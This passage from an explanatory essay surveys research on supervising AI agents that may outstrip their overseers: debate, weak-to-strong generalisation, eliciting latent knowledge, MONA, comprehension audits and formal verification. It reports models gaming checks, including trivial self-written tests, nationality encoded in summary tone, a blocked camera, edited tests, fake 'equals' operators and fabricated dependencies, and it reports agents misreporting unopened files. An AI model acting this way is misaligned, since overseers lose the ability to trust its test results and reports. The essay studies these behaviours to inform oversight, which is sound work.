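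However, some correct arguments lose. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 independent claims to all be true. If each claim has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%, but at 99% each it falls to 37%. Nobody can estimate most probabilities that precisely, so Bob could defeat the argument by giving slightly lower numbers. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. An argument with many overlapping tests may be stable where a long chain of claims is not. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, which is a safer error than accepting false ones. The current version of the paper corrects a mistaken definition of stability in an earlier draft.

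All these rules end with a person judging a small claim correctly. For an untried catalyst, that claim may be about chemistry that nobody has measured. The agent may also have no chain of reasoning to split into small claims. AlphaGo estimated who was winning with a network trained on millions of positions, and people could not have divided that estimate into steps and checked them. An agent that has learned from thousands of reactions may recognise a promising catalyst in much the same way.

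### Training on what people can judge

When nobody can check an answer piece by piece, a supervisor can train the agent on easier questions and hope that it answers the harder ones honestly and well. This relies on generalisation, the agent's ability to apply what it has learned to new cases.

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from the imperfect labels of a weaker one, which stands in for a human supervisor. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, this typically closed about half the gap between the weak model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. A method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers closed nearly 80% of the gap. GPT-4 closed much less of it when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

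The student can surpass its teacher because it already has much of the relevant knowledge. The teacher's labels mainly show it which question to answer, and it may not reproduce errors that lack an easily learned pattern.

Kenton and colleagues tested this with more recent models and longer training. The judge solved 66.7% of the fresh problems on its own, and a model trained on correct answers scored higher. At its peak, the model trained on the judge's verdicts closed about 56% of the gap between those two scores without a critic, and about 76% with one. The judge only had to grade answers, whereas the weak model in the 2023 work had to supply them. Without a critic, the trained model's accuracy later fell, which shows that a model can surpass its judge for a while and then learn to exploit it.

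Easy-to-hard generalisation uses correct labels, but only on easy questions. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions sometimes did as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Newer results show that good performance on one set of problems may not carry over to another. Yu and colleagues' 2026 reward model chose answers fairly well on school mathematics problems but very badly on other reasoning tasks. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards differed more between practised and fresh problems after training on correct answers than after training with a judge, and they don't yet know why, since the two sets of problems came from the same source.

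To measure such generalisation, researchers need hard questions with known answers. A chemist could train her agent on simple reactions and test it on difficult ones that specialists understand. A good result would make her more confident, but the test would still cover only questions that somebody could answer.

### The truth, or what the supervisor would believe

In their 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain why those tests are not conclusive. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief might tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the theft. The AI may have worked out what happened, but people watching the camera would see nothing wrong. The problem is to train the AI to tell them what it knows.

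They could ask it whether the diamond is there and reward correct answers in cases they understand. Two very different ways of answering would earn full marks:

- The AI reports what it has concluded about the diamond.
- The AI predicts what a person would conclude from the camera and says that. Christiano and colleagues call this a human simulator.

The two differ only when people are wrong about the world, and people cannot knowingly label those cases correctly. As with the coffee robot and the vase, the training data cannot be used to tell the two apart.

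Mistakes in the labels make matters worse. Suppose the chemist labels 1,000 catalysts as safe or dangerous and gets 20 wrong. An agent that reports the truth agrees with 98% of her labels, while one that predicts her opinion can agree with all of them, so training would favour the second. Asking a specialist to check the hard cases would expose an agent that imitates the chemist, but not one that imitates the best available specialist.

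Training that favours simple solutions might favour the truth, because reporting a conclusion the model has already reached could be simpler than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues considered this and similar ideas, and described possible cases where each would fail. For instance, if the model understands chemistry very differently from a person, translating its understanding might be harder than predicting what the person would think. The 2023 results are mildly encouraging because GPT-4 did not simply copy its weak teacher's errors. But Burns and colleagues warned that future models may be much better at predicting human errors than GPT-4 was at predicting a small model's errors.

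A perfect score on questions people can judge doesn't distinguish an honest agent from a human simulator, which tells people what they expect to hear. But nobody has shown that an advanced model will become a human simulator.

### When the gap grows

A supervisor might try to oversee a much stronger model in steps. She oversees a slightly stronger model, which then helps to oversee a stronger one, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimate how well this would work. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent, then fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability.

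They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. For general ability they used ratings based on people's votes between chatbots. The table gives the estimated success of oversight when the opponent is 400 points above the first overseer and the number of steps is the best available:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
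|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-playing exercise | 9.4% |

Debate looks like the most successful method, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. Success generally falls further as the gap between the supervisor and the AI widens, and in debate it approaches that 50%.

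The results vary more than the table suggests. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters gained no advantage. In Backdoor Code, attackers improved faster than overseers as models got stronger, but only because more of their hidden flaws worked. Working flaws from stronger models were no harder to spot.

The figures are rough. Engels and colleagues told models to act deceptively, which may differ from deception learned in training, and a role-played escape is very different from a real one. They also tested only single steps and calculated the results of longer chains by assuming that the steps were independent. Every step in a chain has to succeed, so under this assumption five steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time.

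In practice, the steps could depend on one another. If the first model in the chain outputs what the chemist expects to hear, she will mistakenly trust it, and she will then use it to help judge the next model.

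## Restricting the agent to steps its supervisor understands

A developer can restrict the agent to plans its supervisor can already judge, instead of extending the supervisor's judgement to cover whatever the agent might do. Nobody could list all the plans to forbid, but a developer can train the agent so that it gains nothing from plans its supervisor can't follow. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains the agent to be short-sighted and relies on the supervisor to forecast how useful each step will be.

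### Reward by outcome and approval by forecast

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in situation s₁ to choose the action a₁ that maximises the expected value of

r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …,

where r is the reward for each step and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action gets credit for everything that follows from it, whether or not anybody understands how it helped. MONA keeps the first term and replaces all the others with a single number:

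r(s₁, a₁) + A(s₁, a₁).

Here A is the supervisor's approval, which is her forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. She has to make this forecast without seeing what the action led to.

Suppose the chemist's agent first designs a set of durability tests for a new catalyst and then prepares a catalyst to pass them. Any valid set of tests earns 0.2 immediately. The second step earns the share of the tests that the catalyst passes. With γ = 1, the two methods favour different tests:

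| First step | Immediate reward | Chemist's forecast | Reward at the second step | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding tests | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Easy tests | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Here the chemist can see that the easy tests are less useful. Suppose instead that their weakness is too subtle for her to notice, and she forecasts 0.7 for both sets. Ordinary training still favours the easy tests by 0.4. Under MONA the two sets tie at 0.9, so training no longer pushes the agent towards the easy ones. It might still choose them by chance or habit, but it has no reason to seek out weaknesses that she would miss.

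Farquhar and colleagues call the trick with the easy tests multi-step reward hacking, because it needs at least two steps. MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. If the agent could earn more at the second step by faking the test results, MONA would train it to fake them. The agent also still benefits from making a step look more useful than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each step no larger than the supervisor can evaluate accurately, and to use other oversight methods within each step.

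### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three experiments. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same rewards at each step. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

The first experiment resembles the catalyst example. The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting this gap. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, on an already sorted list, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the training reward, but its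 programs did better on good tests that neither agent had seen.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarised each application, with a penalty for any mention of the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A decision that matched the records earned 1 and any other lost 1. In these records, income and expenses pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality did so every time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

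0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never incurred the penalty. In the records, the English applicants had been rejected. The agent had learned to describe their finances more negatively than those of Welsh applicants, and to base its decision on the tone of its description. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

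In one run the researchers reversed the penalty by mistake, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the ordinary agent still hid it. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, in which case removing the penalty would not have made the agent more open.

The third experiment used a four-by-four grid, where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera's view and then score with both boxes. In the version with a neural network, ordinary training produced an agent that did this in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never did it and behaved as intended in 99.9%. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, training with MONA eliminated the behavior.

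In the grid, the researchers also varied the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it was trained to look. A longer horizon made the agent more competent when the approval was unreliable, but it also made the agent more likely to block the camera. Tricks that took more steps appeared only at longer horizons. A designer could in principle set the horizon just below the number of steps the simplest trick takes, but would have to guess that number.

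In all three experiments, MONA only prevented the agent from earning reward that the designers didn't want it to earn. None of the experiments included an excellent plan that the supervisor would have failed to recognise, so they don't measure how much performance would be lost by using MONA in frontier science. Farquhar and colleagues expect some loss, and in 2025 they advised against training current systems with MONA.

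### Letting outcomes back in

The protection depends on how the supervisor arrives at her approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options, from safest to least safe:

| How the supervisor decides what to approve | Consequence |
|---|---|
| She asks whether the step would help her finish the task herself. | The agent is limited to plans she could carry out. |
| She forecasts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on. | She only has to see why the step helps. |
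| She relies on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without telling her that it comes from a trick. |
| She finishes the task in a simulation and scores the result. | The agent may steer her into completing a trick unawares. |
| She lets the agent finish in a simulation and scores the result. | The agent can learn any trick that works in the simulation. |
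| She waits for the real outcome. | This is ordinary training again. |

The language-model experiments used the second option. The researchers also tried a version of the fourth on the loan applications, where a fixed copy of the model made each decision from the agent's summary and its score served as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the fixed copy responded to it. Short-sighted training did not prevent this, because the approval itself now depended on the outcome.

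In these tests the researchers built the approval with knowledge that a real supervisor might lack. In the grid, for example, they calculated it from a policy that already solved the task properly. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed the grid results from the published data and then replaced this ideal approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the probability of cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

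This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

### Would anyone have approved move 37?

MONA relies on the kind of human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to abandon. An agent trained on Go professionals' forecasts would probably have learned to avoid move 37. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. They intend it for tasks where a high score could come from either a brilliant plan or a flaw in the scoring, and nobody can tell which. They would not use it for Go, because the final score is reliable.

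Even there, the agent can take better steps than its supervisor would think of, as long as she can foresee their value. Suppose the chemist would start from her usual mixture and end with a result worth 0.6. The agent proposes a mixture she would never have thought of, but she can see that she could get 0.75 from it. Her approval then leads the agent to a better first step than her own. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if the approval for each step equals the reward an expert would actually earn after it, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every situation. If the approval instead equals the reward that perfect play would earn after the step, the agent plays perfectly.

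But the forecasts have to be correct even for steps the expert would never take, and the chemist can't forecast the result of using an untried catalyst. If she wrongly expects it to be safe and productive, MONA will train the agent to use it. The method keeps the agent away from plans that only the agent understands, but this helps little when the agent and the chemist make the same mistake.

The other reply to the objection is that supervisors learn. After the 2016 match, professionals could study move 37 and recognise similar ideas. If an agent can teach people what it has discovered, they can approve more of its plans without trusting it more.

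### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this in chess. They looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network and taught some of them to four grandmasters, each among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players.

A concept here is a pattern of activity in the network that is stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along a worse line it considered. To find concepts worth teaching, the researchers applied two filters:

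1. They checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not know the concept could learn it from examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games described it better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Each grandmaster then attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

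| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move left a weakness that made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had missed this idea but called it "clever" after seeing the continuation. MONA needs a supervisor who can likewise recognise the value of a step she did not think of.

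The study was small and had no comparison group that practised on other puzzles. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and note that the grandmasters may simply have started looking for stranger moves. The filters had also selected ideas that were easy to teach, at least to another program.

Not everyone applied what they had seen, either. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but then chose another. One rejected a pawn advance because the opponent could reply with a rook move, although AlphaZero had judged that the rook would be badly placed there.

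Finding a move is harder than approving one, so the scores may understate how many of AlphaZero's ideas the grandmasters would have accepted. But every puzzle had a sound answer, so the study didn't test whether the same players would reject an unsound idea that looked equally clever, which a supervisor must also be able to do. Spotting an unsound idea is easier in chess than in chemistry, because a player can follow a proposed line on the board, while the chemist would have only the agent's forecast of how the catalyst will behave.

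### Comprehension audits

Using AI can also reduce a supervisor's understanding. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), software developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well than those who did not. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite this result in proposing that continued AI research depend on whether people still understand it.

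Their immediate concern is that AI will produce more work than people can read, which they expect to happen long before it produces work that experts could not understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Anthropic also reported that by August 2026 its Claude models were leading 26% of its research and development, meaning that they completed most of a task from a general request. Under that definition, a person still approves the result but doesn't have to understand it.

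In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it and then call in the people responsible at short notice, for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes that resembles an oral examination. The staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. The auditors assess five areas:

- the design and the reasons for it;
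- how the software behaves, including how it can fail;
- how the team made its decisions along the way;
- the main findings;
- the analysis of the results, including any anomalies.

The first three require thorough understanding, and the last two require good familiarity. Someone on the team must have an adequate answer to each important question, but no one person has to know everything. The auditors also look for evidence that the team understood the work when approving it, since people could otherwise catch up just before the meeting.

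The team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. The staff can appeal, and the company may not punish individuals for a poor result.

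Auditors could examine only a sample. If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If f is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one, but if f is 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Random audits can therefore detect a general loss of understanding with fairly few audits, but they could easily miss the one team that no longer understands something dangerous.

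Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of such a loss in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Where the researchers found no sign of AI use, people still reviewed about 80% of changes, but they made fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines. For changes made with AI, the comment rate fell to 36% of its early 2024 level. Fewer comments may mean that reviewers paid less attention or that the code was cleaner. The companies' private projects may also differ.

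An audit would show whether people understand what they did, not whether they are right. A physicist in 1880 who could explain every detail of an experiment on the aether would have passed, even though the aether does not exist. Under the proposed rules, errors of scientific judgement do not count as failures of comprehension, and staff do not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows.

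Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot at a leading AI company, with two auditors, about 22 audits and no power to stop anything. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, not counting the time to set up access. The pilot would test whether auditors agree on their grades at least 90% of the time and whether the work fits the schedule. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps in understanding, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to detect the gaps.

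## Checking results instead of following the reasoning

A team that fails a comprehension audit may still have produced a correct result, and people can sometimes confirm it without understanding how the team reached it. Anyone with a calculator can verify that 8,633 is 89 × 97 without knowing how to find factors. A checker is a procedure, such as a proof checker, a test suite or an experiment, for assessing a result without following how the agent found it.

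A checker can replace a supervisor's expertise only if it tests the right thing, the agent can't satisfy it by cheating, and running it does no harm. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly advises that the scoring in tests of AI models must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming. Harm gets less attention because scoring a test rarely hurts anyone. But when the chemist tests a new catalyst, the test could cause the explosion she is worried about.

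### Mathematics

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. This is risky when a language model writes the proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that these models tend to cover gaps with filler that sounds right. A formal proof leaves no gaps, because its author writes every step in a precise language such as Lean. A compiler then verifies each step, according to Aarhus University's account of recent AI systems, while an argument in ordinary language still needs human experts to check it.

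In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. The agents worked for 11 days, proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform. Anthropic reports that people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal.

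Nobody has to read the 13 million lines to trust the result. Even if an agent misstated one of the intermediate theorems, Lean would accept the final theorem only if it followed from what the agents had actually proved. People still have to confirm that the final statement, including the definitions it uses, matches what they meant. They also need to check the list of assumptions behind the proof, which Lean can print, in case an agent assumed what it was supposed to prove.

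Fermat's theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. If someone left out the word "positive", the statement would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the agents would never find a proof. Other mistakes are more dangerous because they make the proof easier. If someone wrote that n must be both greater than 2 and less than 2, the theorem would be trivially true because no such n exists. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and a careless reader would think that it proved Fermat's theorem.

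Checking the statement is harder in more specialised fields. On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of algebraic objects called class groups. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents had done the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer had checked the main theorems. Only someone who knows number theory can tell whether a formal statement about class groups is the intended one, whereas a schoolchild can understand Fermat's statement. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians are confident in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, because Lean has checked it. Lean greatly reduces how much an expert has to read, but an expert still had to confirm that the formal statement described those equations.

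### A counterexample without an explanation

Some results are easy to check even without a formal proof. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points can end up in the same place.

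In July 2026, the AI model Claude Fable helped find a map of three-dimensional space that breaks this rule. The mathematician Terence Tao gives the formula in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The Jacobian is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

The third coordinate of the result is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. For the second point this is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, as it should be. Eight more calculations like this confirm that the points give the same result. Checking the Jacobian takes longer but is also routine. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently confirms the counterexample in Isabelle, another proof checker.

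Finding the map was much harder. The Jacobian of such a map can have up to 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them had to be zero. A typical polynomial of the same degree as the map has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

Mathematicians could check the map before they could explain it. Tao later presented an explanation that starts from a typical cubic polynomial, which is the product of three linear ones. It can therefore be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, and these give the three points. He still has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one of the steps. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, gives simple reasons for which terms appear in the formula but describes the choice of coefficients as an open problem.

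The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions but leaves the two-dimensional case open. It was safe to check because mathematicians would have lost only a little time if the formula had been wrong.

### What software tests miss

Programmers mostly check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. They can try only a small sample of the possible inputs. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. An agent that can see the sample may write a program that works only on those inputs.

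*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests can miss. The researchers gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agents received a written specification and tests of individual features, but the researchers withheld tests that combined those features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden one would also group the results. The specification required the combinations too, so a correct program would pass both sets.

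The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but one of them, Claude Code, had a pass rate 43–48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The gap grew with the size of the task. When the reference solution was under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it may come from agents that built each feature honestly and failed to make the features work together. A supervisor who sees only the visible results can't distinguish that failure from reward hacking.

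### How often models cheat

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured deliberate shortcuts more directly by making honest success impossible. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description, for example by requiring an output of 3 when the correct output was 2. They told the models to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong, so any model that passed had cheated.

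GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on tasks from real software projects with one altered test, but only 2.9% on short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote programs that recognised the test inputs, or changed what "equals" meant so that every comparison succeeded.

Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce cheating. Hiding the tests cut it to nearly zero but made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them but not from cheating in other ways. In a version of the software tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. When the researchers let it flag a task for a person and stop, the rate fell to 9%. This option reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

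Newer models still cheat, although the figures come from different tests and are not directly comparable:

- According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when its instructions discouraged cheating.
- Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems.
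- METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. As The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains, METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating.

There are also signs of improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a test designed to provoke dishonesty, GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its coding work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. In December, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

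Cheating matters most on difficult tasks. Suppose an agent cheats its way past the tests on 54% of the tasks it can't solve. Out of 100 tasks:

| Tasks the agent can solve | Honest passes | Passes by cheating | Share of passes that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 5 | 94% |
| 50 | 50 | 27 | 65% |
| 10 | 10 | 49 | 17% |

The quality of the agent and the tests is the same in every row, but a pass means much less when the work is near the limit of the agent's ability. A supervisor may not know which row applies, especially if the task is also beyond her expertise.

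Catching a cheat may not stop others from copying it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with agents that could see their teammates' work. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated without an example to follow. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem.

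A supervisor also can't rely on the agents to report what they did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found that every model it tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time. When asked about it later, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. It didn't tell the user in about four-fifths of those runs, or roughly half of all runs.

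Tests can also pass because an agent has changed the program's environment. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), an agent setting up existing software lacked a component, so it wrote a replacement and the tests passed. Telling agents not to do this made it less common but didn't eliminate it.

### Proving that software is correct

Formal verification uses a proof that covers all inputs instead of testing a sample of them. Programmers state exactly what the software must do, and a proof checker confirms that the code does it. A table of memorised answers would fail this check because it gives wrong outputs for inputs outside the table.

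The best evidence for the method comes from compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to many compilers and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They tested CompCert, which has a formally verified core, for about six years of processor time and found no translation errors in that core, though they had found such errors in every other compiler. The errors they did find in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover.

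Labor used to be the main obstacle to formally verifying software. Verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. If agents can write 13 million lines of checked mathematics in 11 days, software proofs may soon take much less human labor.

The objection is that a result can satisfy an incomplete specification and still be wrong. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and an agent could prove that it does. The programmer also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to notice for sorting, but a specification for an operating system has many more places where a requirement could be missing.

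A proof also relies on assumptions about everything outside the verified code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems in 2017 and found 16 bugs, most of which came from mistaken assumptions about the unverified software that the systems relied on. Similarly, an agent might prove that a program controlling the chemist's reactor always keeps the pressure within the limit, assuming that pressure changes by at most 2 bar per degree. The proof would be valid, but the vessel could still burst when the unexpected reaction started at 87 °C.

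Formal verification works well against an agent that cheats on tests, but the supervisor can't use it to find out that she has asked for the wrong thing. It also doesn't require running the program, whereas ordinary tests do and so need a copy of anything the program might damage, such as a live database.

### Laboratory science

A laboratory experiment is both a check and a form of exploration, because a chemist learns whether a new catalyst is safe by using it.

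She can reduce the danger by starting with a tiny sample, but this also makes the test less informative. A reaction produces heat throughout its volume and loses it through the walls of the vessel. A vessel ten times as wide, tall and deep holds a thousand times as much material but has only a hundred times as much wall, so a reaction that stays cool in a test tube may overheat in a full-sized reactor. She may have to run the more dangerous full-sized test to find out.

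Automated laboratories also raise the question of who interprets the results. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Software planned the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. In 2024, a group of chemists led by Leeman re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automated X-ray analysis was unreliable and that many of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were less neatly arranged than the software assumed. It took experts to notice that the check had not established what its designers thought it had. The error hurt nobody and did not come from the software cheating.

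One common safeguard is to screen for known hazards. ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that Bran, Cox and colleagues described in 2024, checks whether a molecule is a controlled chemical or an explosive before helping to make it. It also warns the user about molecules that closely resemble controlled ones. This screening is useful for hazards that somebody has already recorded. For a molecule that nobody has made, it relies on similarity to known chemicals, which can be badly misleading. Methanol and ethanol have similar structures, for example, but methanol is much more toxic.

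Experiments are also becoming scarce relative to hypotheses. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

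These are scientists' impressions, not counts of hypotheses, but an example shows how testing can fall behind. If the chemist's agent proposes 200 catalysts a month and her laboratory can test 20, the backlog grows by 180 a month. She could start skipping tests, or she could let the agent choose the 20 most promising catalysts. But an agent that overrates certain catalysts will rank those near the top. Including a few randomly chosen catalysts in each month's batch would at least show her how good the agent's rankings are.

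### Strategy

Strategic advice is even harder to check, because its results appear slowly, usually come only once and depend on how a rival responds. A supervisor may have little evidence for judging the advice except the agent's record in past decisions or simulated conflicts.

Even a superhuman record at Go can be misleading. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, even though it was not good at Go in general. It let KataGo surround a group of its stones, then surrounded the ring of stones KataGo had formed. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. The same strategy worked against other leading programs, and human experts learned to win with it without a computer's help.

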